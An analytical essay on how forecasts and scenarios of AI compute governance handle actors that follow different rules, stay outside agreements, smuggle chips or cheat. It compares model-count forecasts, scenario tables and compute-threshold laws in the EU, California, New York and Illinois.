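# Modelling divergence among actors in AI compute-governance scenarios and forecasts

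## Compute controls, scenarios and forecasts

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Compute governance uses rules about this computing power to influence who develops AI, how quickly, and under whose supervision. Governments already regulate compute through export controls and reporting duties, and some researchers want an international limit. Officials and researchers write forecasts, scenarios and plans to anticipate what such controls would do. Many of these assume, explicitly or not, that every country and company follows one set of rules. In practice, some actors are subject to different laws, some never join an agreement, and others smuggle chips, cheat or leave. An analysis that omits these actors may predict effects that a control will not have.

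### Why governments regulate chips

Developers build AI systems from data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm at almost no cost, and no government can recall it, but only one company can use a chip at a time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names four properties that make compute governable: large installations are easy to detect, owners can deny users access, anyone can count the chips and look up their rated speed, and few firms make them.

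A cluster of 20,000 H100s (the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024) draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking, which is hard to hide from an electricity company or a satellite. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) puts the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC at about 90 per cent of its market segment and the Korean memory maker SK Hynix at about 60 per cent of its own. Five chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for most of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI.

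The limits of detection matter a good deal for modelling cheating. An owner can put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant. Inspectors cannot tell what its chips are computing just by finding the building.

### Thresholds, export controls and a proposed cap

A compute threshold attaches legal duties to a model once its training uses more than a set amount of compute. Compute is usually measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. At that rate,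 10^25 FLOP takes roughly a thousand A100s running for a year, or about two and a half thousand if the chips reach only 40 per cent of their rated speed. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter. They argue that regulators can use training compute to identify which models deserve a closer look, but that it is too crude a proxy to determine what safeguards each one needs.

Export controls restrict who may buy the hardware. On 7 October 2022 the United States banned the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, and restricted the equipment and software for making such chips. Such a rule needs a performance limit, and manufacturers can design chips that stay within it. Nvidia built the H20 to comply. The Institute for Progress estimates that Nvidia's H100 and H200 exceeded the limit then in force almost tenfold.

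An international cap on training exists only as a proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one. It was drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and approve and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would have been illegal. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility.

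On Dean's figures, an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen of them running at 40 per cent of that speed would pass 10^22 FLOP in under three weeks but would need about five years to reach 10^24. The limit on chips therefore helps enforce the prohibition at 10^24 fairly well, but hardly helps enforce the monitoring requirement at 10^22. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

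### Units: H100-equivalents and effective compute

FLOP totals measure how much computation is done. To measure the capacity of a mixed stock of AI chips, most modellers use H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same processing power. Epoch AI calculates this by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. The peak rate of Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

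The unit is based on chip specifications, and real performance can differ. Performance also depends on memory and the links between chips, especially when a company is running models rather than training them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity. The choice of unit can also change a country's apparent share of compute. The Europe 2031 project's *Compute Forecast* puts China at around 5 per cent of global compute in H100-equivalents but 11.5 per cent in gigawatts, because Chinese hardware needs more power for the same work.

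Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose two developers each train a model with 10^24 FLOP, but the second uses methods that reach the same ability with a quarter of the operations. Measured against the first developer's methods, the second has 4 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute. The second developer therefore has a considerably stronger model, although both obeyed the same cap on physical compute.

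Heim and Koessler regard effective compute as a better proxy for risk than a raw count of operations, but much harder to measure. They cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, although fine-tuning, a common way to make them, usually adds only around 1 per cent to the operations. Scher and colleagues would restrict some research as well as training, because algorithms can still improve when physical compute is capped.

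### Forecasts, scenarios and plans

A forecast, in the strict sense, is a probability that someone can later score. An example is "There is a 20 per cent chance that a party withdraws from the agreement before 2030." By 2030 the answer will be yes or no, and over many such forecasts one can check whether events given a 20 per cent chance happen about a fifth of the time. Writers also use the word more loosely for single figures, such as Dean's projection that the world's stock of AI compute will grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, to 100 million H100-equivalents. Anyone will be able to measure the error in that figure, but it includes no probability to test. Many forecasts about controls predict what will happen if governments adopt a particular rule, so no one can score them if governments never adopt it.

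A scenario is a connected story of what could happen. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers five for testing policies and gives no likelihood for any of them. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, also chose not to assign likelihoods. It began with nine yes-or-no questions about the future, which allow 512 combinations, and discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. One question is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, bind themselves to restrict the development of powerful models. The answer can only be one or zero, so a treaty with a cheating member has no separate value and can enter only when the authors write the narrative.

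A plan sets out what its authors recommend, though it may be written as a story. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, has published both a scenario and a plan. *AI 2027*, released in April 2025, is a scenario built on forecasts. According to the nonprofit's *About Us*, more than a dozen tabletop exercises and outside forecasters informed it. *AI 2040*, or Plan A, is "a recommendation, not a prediction", and describes the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence until 2040.

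These categories overlap in practice. Dean wrote *Compute Forecast* as a supplement to AI 2027 and describes its sections on the production and distribution of chips as largely independent of the story. The later sections, on how a leading company would use its chips, depend on the story's assumption of rapid progress, so they are not separate evidence for it. Scenarios can also serve advocacy. Anthropic, an American developer with Chinese competitors, presents two scenarios for 2028 to argue for the policies it thinks will keep the United States ahead.

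### Five kinds of divergence

An actor is a government, bloc or developer that a model treats as making its own decisions, and a regime is the set of compute rules that binds a group of actors. Divergence is any departure by an actor from the regime that the model assumes. It does not imply wrongdoing, because a company that fully obeys its own country's law still diverges if the modeller assumed a different law.

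| Kind of divergence | Example | What a modeller can see |
|---|---|---|
| Following a different lawful rule | A developer trains at 5 × 10^25 FLOP in a country with no threshold | Almost everything, since laws are public |
| Staying outside an agreement | A state declines to sign a cap and trains above it | Who has signed, but less of what the non-party builds |
| Obtaining restricted compute | A firm under export controls buys smuggled chips from a broker abroad | Traces, such as customs records and court cases, from which to estimate a total |
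| Violating in secret | A party trains a model in a data centre that it never declared | Nothing directly, while the concealment works |
| Leaving openly | A party announces its withdrawal and resumes large training runs | The exit when it happens, but not its date beforehand |

The modeller has to estimate something different for each of these kinds. For a non-party, the modeller knows that the actor exists and has to estimate how capable it is. Scher and colleagues, for example, roughly estimate that an American pause alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would likely hold for a couple of years before someone else did. For a covert project, meaning development that a party hides from the others, the modeller must also estimate the probability that it exists. For open withdrawal, the modeller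 mainly has to estimate when it will happen.

The line between lawful and unlawful is less clear than the table suggests. Leakage is compute that reaches a restricted actor despite a rule, and some of it is legal. The American controls of 2022 covered chip sales but left a possible loophole for renting chips through a cloud service. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* discusses this loophole and proposals to close it. A modeller who counts only smuggling will miss any compute obtained this way.

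Poor visibility also biases the data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025. The estimate excludes smuggled chips, and Epoch AI warns that their number may be significant. Using the 5 per cent figure in a model without correcting it amounts to assuming that no chips were smuggled.

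### Whom a rule binds

To say that an actor has diverged, a modeller first has to decide which rules applied to it. A rule can cover an actor because of where its computers are, who owns it, or where it sells its model. Suppose a Chinese company trains a model in a Malaysian data centre and offers it to customers in Germany. A rule based on location would treat the company as a Malaysian actor, and a rule based on ownership would treat it as a Chinese one. The EU AI Act would also apply, because it covers models offered in the EU.

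A company can avoid each test in a different way. It can escape a rule about location by building or renting abroad, a rule about ownership by working through a firm of another nationality, and a rule about sales by staying out of the market, though it then loses those customers. Lawmakers sometimes combine tests for this reason. The American executive order of 2023, since revoked, had a reporting provision for foreign customers who rented large amounts of compute, which was therefore based on the nationality of the user as well as the machine.

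The choice of test also changes the numbers. Dean estimates that China's four largest technology companies owned 9 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024, while users in China had 14 per cent. The difference comes from an assumption that China used about half of the compute owned outside the United States and China, much of it in Malaysia and Singapore. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* likewise distinguishes between how much compute exists, who owns it and who uses it. Epoch AI finds that about 10 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China, roughly twice the share it attributes to Chinese owners. The two Epoch AI figures come from different records and cover different periods, so the gap between them does not measure smuggling or foreign ownership.

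## Assuming that everyone follows one set of rules

Many forecasts and scenarios make the single-regime assumption, which is that every actor faces the same rules and follows them. It then makes no difference whether a rule attaches to the machine, the owner or the customer. A forecaster can build in the assumption by pooling, which means adding all the world's developers into a single total, so that the model contains no separate actors who could diverge. A scenario writer can keep the actors separate but write uniform scenarios, each of which puts the whole world under one arrangement, such as a global halt, and then compare them.

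Some papers openly propose a single regime. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for instance, calls for worldwide limits on compute and discusses 10^25 FLOP as an initial ceiling for a training run. Others implicitly assume one by treating different rules as if they were the same. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) groups together the American executive order of 2023, the EU AI Act, a draft Chinese law and the work of Britain's AI Safety Institute, and describes 10^26 FLOP as the standard that has emerged for extra scrutiny. But the EU's threshold is a tenth of that figure, and the American order is no longer in force.

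### Counting models from one total

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many AI models will pass fixed compute thresholds by the end of 2028. The number matters to officials because they need a much smaller regulator if a threshold covers five models than if it covers three hundred. The forecast uses data for 2017 to 2023 from Epoch AI's list of notable AI models, which includes estimates of training compute.

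The projection starts from one compute total for the whole world. It blends two estimates of yearly growth, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, into 4.1-fold, which is closer to the lower estimate (a plain average would be almost 4.9). The choice of growth rate greatly affects the result. From 2023 to 2028, growth of 3.4-fold a year multiplies the total by about 450, 4.1-fold by about 1,160, and 6.3-fold by about 9,900.

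Developers also spend this compute on experiments and on serving customers, so Kumar and Manning next estimate the share that goes into released models. They then divide that amount between models of different sizes, drawing the largest model's share at random from between 5 and 50 per cent. If all the models released in a year used 10^28 FLOP between them, the largest would have used between 5 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^27 FLOP. A share of 50 per cent leaves room for at most one other model of the same size, and a share of 5 per cent for at most nineteen. Kumar and Manning use the amount of compute that goes to models of each size to work out how many such models there are, and then count those above each threshold. They repeat the calculation with new draws to get a range of counts.

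"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" estimates that by the end of 2028 there will be between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP (90 per cent interval, median 165) and between 45 and 148 above 10^26 (90 per cent interval, median 81). More models pass these fixed thresholds each year as training runs grow. The median forecast for models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far stays at 14 to 16 a year, because that threshold rises with the largest run.

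Kumar and Manning tested the method by comparing its results for 2020 to 2023 with the models that developers had actually released. This is a fairly weak test, because those years are part of the data they used to build their own model. The test also doesn't show how well the method works for the higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which no model had passed by 2023. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in its data to do so was Grok-3, which the American developer xAI released in February 2025.

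The single-regime assumption comes from using one total for all developers. An American company with its own data centres and a Chinese company under export controls both draw on that total, and the same growth rate applies to both. The calculation also leaves out reactions to thresholds, although a real developer might train a model just below one. None of the inputs is a rule, so the intervals do not account for a future cap or tighter export controls. Kumar and Manning caution that their figures are not counts of the models covered by a law, since coverage would depend on further tests, such as where a company offers its model.

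Epoch AI's own forecast also treats the world as a single pool but calculates the total differently. It projects the size of the largest training run from investment, hardware performance per dollar and the length of the run, then uses the historical pattern to place the other models below it. Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. A conservative variant gives 61 in 2030 and an aggressive one 528. If the median count grew at a steady rate between those dates, it would reach about 118 at the end of 2028, well within Kumar and Manning's range. Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence for either than it would be if they were independent.

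In the conservative variant, only one or two developers keep up their investment, and three models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest. The median variant has 11 such models in 2030, and the aggressive variant has 56. A pooled model can therefore represent how concentrated the industry is, but not whether a given rule binds the surviving developers. This omission is serious because Epoch AI's own *AI in 2030* names tight regulation among the most credible reasons why present trends might break.

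### Four futures for the whole world

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and uses them to organise about 400 research questions. Both authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favour the first of the four.

In *Off Switch and Halt*, governments build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and later use them, possibly for decades. In *US National Project*, the American government races to build superintelligent AI, keeps it from rivals, and uses its lead to control AI development worldwide. *Light-Touch* is close to the world of 2025, in which private companies develop AI with little intervention. In *Threat of Sabotage*, the great powers restrain one another by threatening to disable any project that goes too far. Barnett and Scher rate each scenario for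 four dangers, including the danger that the world becomes stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

| Future | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

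The ratings are the authors' judgements rather than the output of a quantitative model. Only the halt puts every country under the same rule. In the national project, the United States exempts itself from limits it imposes on others. But each future is still a single arrangement for the whole world and is rated as a whole.

Barnett and Scher acknowledge that this is a simplification and write that reality will likely involve "some mix" of the four futures. Their example, however, is a mix of policies, in which an American national project would try to stop powerful AI from spreading and the same efforts would help a later halt. They also explain how one future could turn into another over time. A national project might change course and impose a halt, and rivals who become worried about a light-touch world might start threatening sabotage. None of the four futures has different actors living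 under different arrangements at once, such as the United States and Europe halting while China runs its own national project, or most governments joining a halt while a few leave their companies alone.

They come closest to such a world when they ask where a short pause should begin. They suggest that a pause by the United States alone may be enough for a time if its lead is large enough, but that China has to pause too if the lead is small or absent. They doubt that an American halt could last on its own, because other countries would eventually catch up. This is a useful analysis of divergence, but the table of risks has no row for a halt in one country.

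A reader cannot fill in that row by averaging, either. Loss of control is rated low under a halt and high under Light-Touch, but the risk is not necessarily middling when half of the world's developers halt. If a single uncontrolled system could cause the catastrophe that Barnett and Scher fear, the risk depends mainly on the most reckless developer still at work. The risk of misuse may work differently, since each additional developer who releases a dangerous model gives more people access to one. The four columns would therefore need separate rules for combining two futures, and Barnett and Scher do not supply any.

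### Scenario tables in two feasibility studies

Two papers from 2026 use uniform scenarios more narrowly, to find out which technical controls would suit which kind of regime. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates how well each of 20 controls on chips and data centres fits four scenarios: regulation by one country, an agreement between two, a multilateral treaty with a body to verify it, and self-regulation by industry. The controls range from the billing records that cloud companies already keep to meters inside a chip that would count its operations.

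National regulators do best with tools that already exist or nearly exist, such as licences, cloud records and customer identity checks. A treaty depends most on the tools that are furthest from ready. Ansari cites an estimate that chip-based controls would need 18 months to 4 years of development and another 4 years to spread widely enough, a total of five and a half to eight years.

Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) applies the same approach to inference, or running a model after training. It has 20 new controls and changes the scenarios slightly, combining bilateral and multilateral agreements into one and adding another for cloud platforms and model marketplaces, which can impose conditions on every model they carry. Ansari calls a control a "lever" where it would be central to a regime.

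| Scenario | Best-suited hardware controls | Levers among the 20 inference controls | Who remains outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country's regulation | Cloud records, customer checks, licences | 7 | Developers and data centres abroad |
| Agreement between two countries | Chip tracking, export controls | 5, together with treaties | All other states |
| Multilateral treaty | On-chip meters, inspections | 5, together with two-country agreements | Non-parties |
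| Industry self-regulation | Cloud records and other voluntary measures | 1 | Companies that do not volunteer |
| Platforms and marketplaces | Not in the hardware study | 10 | Models on a user's own machines |

Merging two-country pacts with broad treaties makes sense for Ansari's purpose, because the parties to either can set up a shared authority to certify evidence. In a study of divergence, however, merging them hides a large difference, because a pact between the United States and China would leave every other state unbound, whereas a broad treaty might leave only a few.

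Ansari rates each scenario separately, so the ratings don't cover mixed worlds in which several scenarios hold at once. Yet Ansari concludes that a comprehensive regime would probably need a combination of them, and recommends pairing national regulation with control by marketplaces. Combining the columns by hand gives this pair ten different levers, the same number as the marketplace alone, because all seven of the national regulator's levers are also levers for a marketplace. The pair does add legal force and different actors. Combining the marketplace with an international agreement instead gives 13 levers. Neither total shows what happens when one country regulates strictly and its neighbour relies on voluntary promises, a situation in which Ansari notes that a determined company could move its inference abroad.

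Ansari does consider actors who evade controls, but in a separate table with 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles. Ansari rates no inference control as adequate against a highly capable state that runs its own models. Ansari deliberately keeps the tables apart because one covers how well a control fits a regime and the other how well it resists attack. A reader who wants to know how a control would perform under a treaty with a cheating state has to guess from both. Rating every control against every adversary in every scenario would take 960 judgements (20 × 4 × 12), and even the 80 in the existing scenario table were made by one author, with no second rater to check them.

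*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* comes closer to describing a world where actors follow different rules. It proposes four institutions that would coexist: national regulation, an international agency, a treaty on chips and an American-led partnership of allies. A state could belong to some and not others. But the paper recommends what governments should build, so a modeller would still have to estimate which states would join which institutions.

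### Reasons for pooling

There are three partly valid reasons for ignoring divergence: totals may be easier to forecast than the shares of individual actors, data about actors may be too poor to use, and simple scenarios are easier to compare.

A forecaster can estimate total compute without knowing who will buy the chips, because few companies make advanced chips and their factory capacity indicates how many will exist. Dean projected from the supply chain that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, then divided the total between companies. Many errors about buyers cancel out in the total, since a chip that Meta decides not to buy will probably go to another buyer. Totals are also a useful check on a scenario's assumptions. When Epoch AI added up all the training runs in each of its three draft scenarios, it found that two would need an unreasonable amount of power in 2030,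 so it lowered its assumptions about investment.

Totals are hard to forecast, however. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions to the world's computing capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but have grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The Europe 2031 project, which draws on the AI Futures Project's earlier forecast, expects bottlenecks in chipmaking to slow the growth of AI compute from around 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold by 2031. Five years of growth at 2.2-fold a year would multiply the stock of compute by about 52, but if the yearly rate fell in even steps to 1.25-fold over that period, the stock would grow only about 14-fold.

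Pooling also produces a separate error when actors grow at different speeds. Suppose two blocs start with equal compute, and one grows sixfold a year while the other grows twofold. Their total grows fourfold in the first year. A forecaster who extends that rate for five years predicts a 1,024-fold increase, but the total would grow about 3,900-fold, because the faster bloc soon holds nearly all the compute. Actual growth rates do differ. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world as a whole.

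But extrapolating each actor separately can fail just as badly, because no company's compute can grow faster than the world's supply of chips forever. Epoch AI expects that if the leading developers come to hold a much larger share of the world's compute, their growth will depend more directly on total production. A forecaster therefore needs to model both total compute and each actor's share of it, so that the actors' combined compute never exceeds the total.

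The complaint about data has weakened. Epoch AI now publishes company-by-company estimates of AI chip ownership from 2022 to the end of 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's compute at the end of that period, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Modellers can therefore treat these five companies separately from everyone else.

It is harder to establish who uses the chips, which is what matters for training. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates OpenAI's stock from the electrical capacity that OpenAI added each year, assuming that the new chips were the same mixture of models that Nvidia sold that year. If OpenAI received newer chips than the average customer, the estimate will be wrong. National shares are uncertain too. In Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers, China has 15 per cent of the computing power, about three times the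 share that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese owners in its chip ownership data, though the two datasets do not cover the same machines.

Smuggling provides a better argument for pooling. An Nvidia chip that a broker smuggles into China still appears in Nvidia's sales, so a world total based on sales includes it, and only the national shares are wrong. Small numbers are another reason to pool when counting models. Epoch AI lists 70 notable models for 2023 and knows the training compute of 44. In the median year historically, only three models were within a factor of ten of the largest. That is too few to show a separate trend for the United States, China or Europe. Kumar and Manning could hardly have fitted a growth rate for each bloc near the frontier, whatever they thought of the single-regime assumption.

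Whether pooling does harm depends on what the modeller wants to know. Someone planning power stations or chip factories needs to know total compute, so who owns the chips matters less. A government considering a cap on training needs to know the largest run that anyone will carry out. Suppose that the cap is 10^26 FLOP and that one developer not subject to it can carry out a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A model that assumes everyone follows the cap would put the largest run at 10^26 FLOP, which is too low by a factor of five, even if that developer has too little of the world's compute to change the total much.

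Uniform scenarios are simpler to compare. If three blocs can each adopt one of four regimes, there are 64 possible worlds, and only four are uniform. Nobody can write 64 careful scenarios, and a minister could not use them. But comparing only the uniform four may give the wrong ranking. In Barnett and Scher's table, the halt looks safest on almost every count, assuming it covers everyone. A government deciding whether to start a halt also has to consider one that some countries ignore, and might find that a less ambitious regime with more members does better.

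A modeller can examine this without writing all 64 worlds. They can start from a uniform halt and move one bloc at a time to each of the other three regimes, which gives nine further worlds. These show which bloc's absence would do the most damage, but not what would happen if two blocs stayed out together.

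## Rules that differ between jurisdictions

To move a bloc into a different regime, a modeller has to know what triggers a duty under each of that regime's laws, which developers the duty applies to, when it takes effect and whether anyone enforces it. Two laws with the same compute threshold can cover different models if they differ on any of the other points.

### Four laws with a compute threshold

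Under the EU AI Act, models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP are presumed to pose systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. *Article 51* requires the Commission to change the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary.

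The Act covers a company that only offers a model as a download, or that uses it internally for work essential to a service it sells, because both count as placing the model on the EU market.

California's SB 53 has a higher compute threshold and adds a revenue test. The law, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same compute and revenue thresholds.

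| Law | Trigger | Whom it reaches | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Providers on the EU market | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Fines |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Frontier developers, with no express territorial limit | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
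| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Frontier developers; large ones active in the state must also file a disclosure statement | January 2027, with risk plans and audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The American entries come from the AGORA text, a bill published by the New York State Senate (2026) and the pre-signature version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives California's start date, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms the penalties and phased start in the signed Illinois act. On these dates, only the EU and California laws apply in December 2026. A model that treats all four as one regime would be wrong about New York and Illinois until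 January 2027, and about Illinois's audits until January 2028.

Suppose a company with $200 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and offers it worldwide in February 2027. In the EU, the company has the full set of duties for models with systemic risk. In the three American states, it has only the lighter duties, and it doesn't face the civil penalties in the table, because under all three laws they apply only to developers above the revenue line. If the company had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP instead, the EU's law would still cover the model, but none of the three state laws would.

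The laws also count compute differently when one company modifies another's model. Suppose the original took 9 × 10^25 FLOP and the second company adds 2 × 10^25. California's definition includes both the original training and later modifications, so the modified model's total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and it appears to be a new frontier model. The Commission's guidelines treat the second company as a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the original compute. Here it uses 22 per cent, so in the EU the duties stay with the original developer.

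China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China and do not mention training compute. A modeller therefore can't use a forecast of training runs to work out how many models the measures cover, and would also have to check for later Chinese rules.

Enforcement is the hardest of these facts to model. The American penalties are small for the companies that face them, since $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of the revenue of any developer above the $500 million line. The EU could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so there is little evidence of how often it will. The analyst Anton Leicht considers enforcement against the leading developers politically fragile. A cautious modeller would therefore run the EU rules twice, once with full compliance and once with weak enforcement.

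### Twenty jurisdictions without a leading developer

Most governments regulate AI models that foreign companies build. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules in 19 countries and the EU, including Britain, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and South Korea. No developer based in these jurisdictions has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California uses. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada come closest, but published estimates put their models below it.

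Five researchers searched official gazettes, legal databases and ministry websites between 8 June and 30 July 2026, using the same search terms everywhere. They used only primary texts and extracted much of the material with the help of AI tools. They coded each provision on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. When a completed search found nothing on a subject, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction. Schwab and colleagues chose the sample deliberately and warn against generalising from it. They excluded military rules, the United States and China.

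Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions, all except South Africa, Peru and Switzerland, define general-purpose AI or something close to it. Fifteen of the seventeen use a written description, the kind of content a model produces, or both to identify the models they mean. Only the EU and South Korea add a capability trigger, such as an amount of training compute, and a power to designate particular models.

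However, the fifteen include France and Germany, because Schwab and colleagues coded their national definitions separately from EU law. The EU AI Act, including its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, applies directly in both countries. That leaves thirteen jurisdictions without a numerical criterion to help determine whether a definition covers a model.

A forecast based on compute can't count the models covered by the rules in these thirteen jurisdictions, because Kumar and Manning's method needs a threshold in FLOP and the rules don't give one. Canada, Nigeria and Taiwan, for instance, define generative AI by what it produces. A definition such as "a model that generates text or images" could cover a small image generator as well as the largest chatbot.

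Their data are also weakest for small models. They used Epoch AI's list, which includes only models that meet a notability criterion, such as more than a thousand citations, a training cost above $1 million or more than a million monthly users. Kumar and Manning warn that this makes their counts too low, especially for models far smaller than the largest. A written description would include many of these missing models.

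The definitions differ even in what they count. Half of the 52 that Schwab and colleagues found describe a model, four describe a complete system built on one, and eight refer only to "AI" or "technology". Thousands of products can use the same model, so a definition could cover one item or several thousand, depending on how a regulator reads it.

The figure of fifteen overstates the difficulty for binding duties on developers. Only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law, and only five binding instruments define the class. Three are from the EU and South Korea. The other two, an Australian standard for suppliers of internet services and a Brazilian resolution on the use of AI in courts, do not place their duties on model developers. Schwab and colleagues found binding, economy-wide duties on providers to assess systemic risk only in the EU and South Korea, the same two jurisdictions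 that use compute thresholds.

A modeller who wants to know how many models carry such duties can therefore start with the thresholds in these two places and treat most of the other rules as guidance. This could soon change, because bills in Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria would place mandatory duties on providers. A modeller could give each bill a probability of passing, but even a correct forecast of which bills pass would not show how many models they cover.

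### Estimating how many models the EU covers

Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Developers may train and offer some of these only outside the EU, for example in China, and the EU AI Act would not cover those. If that were true of 30 per cent of the models, about 115 would remain in scope, and the 90 per cent interval would fall from 103–306 to about 72–214.

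The 30 per cent share is illustrative. With 20 per cent outside the EU, the number in scope would be 132, and with 40 per cent it would be 99. The adjusted interval is also too narrow because it treats the share as known.

To replace the illustrative figure, a modeller needs a list of large models that records where each one is available. Using the developer's nationality instead could give the wrong answer. A Chinese company that lets Europeans download its model has placed it on the EU market, so the share of large models that are Chinese could be well above the share that fall outside EU scope. An American company could also keep a model out of Europe.

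The Commission can remove models from the count or add them. If N is the forecast number above the threshold, m the share offered in the EU, r the share of those whose providers successfully contest the presumption, and d the number designated below the threshold, then:

models covered = N × m × (1 − r) + d

If one provider in ten succeeds and the Commission designates five smaller models, the total becomes 165 × 0.7 × 0.9 + 5, or about 109, which is close to 115. The share of models offered in the EU therefore matters much more than these two adjustments, unless the Commission uses its powers very often. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would also matter more than they do, since Kumar and Manning's median at that level is 81 models, and 70 per cent of that is about 57.

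Two of the reasons Kumar and Manning gave in April 2025 for a possible overcount have since weakened. They were unsure whether the Act would cover image and video generators, but under the Commission's guidelines a text-to-image or text-to-video model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP. They also thought models released before August 2025 might not be covered, but the Commission gives providers of those models until August 2027 to comply, well before the forecast period ends.

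### Do strict rules spread or drive developers away?

The share of models offered in the EU may depend on the rules. Some expect strict rules to spread, because a company would rather build one product for its strictest market than several versions. Others expect companies to withhold models from strict markets or move their work elsewhere.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national standard, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as in the rest of the country. This is a prediction rather than an observation of what developers did, and the firm published it before two of the three laws had taken effect.

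There is better evidence that legislatures copy one another. New York rewrote its law to bring it closer to California's, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Illinois modelled its act largely on those two laws but, according to the firm's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), became the first state to require independent safety audits. This copying changes the law itself, so a modeller can represent it by giving more jurisdictions the same rule. The copying doesn't show that companies would follow a strict rule where no law requires it.

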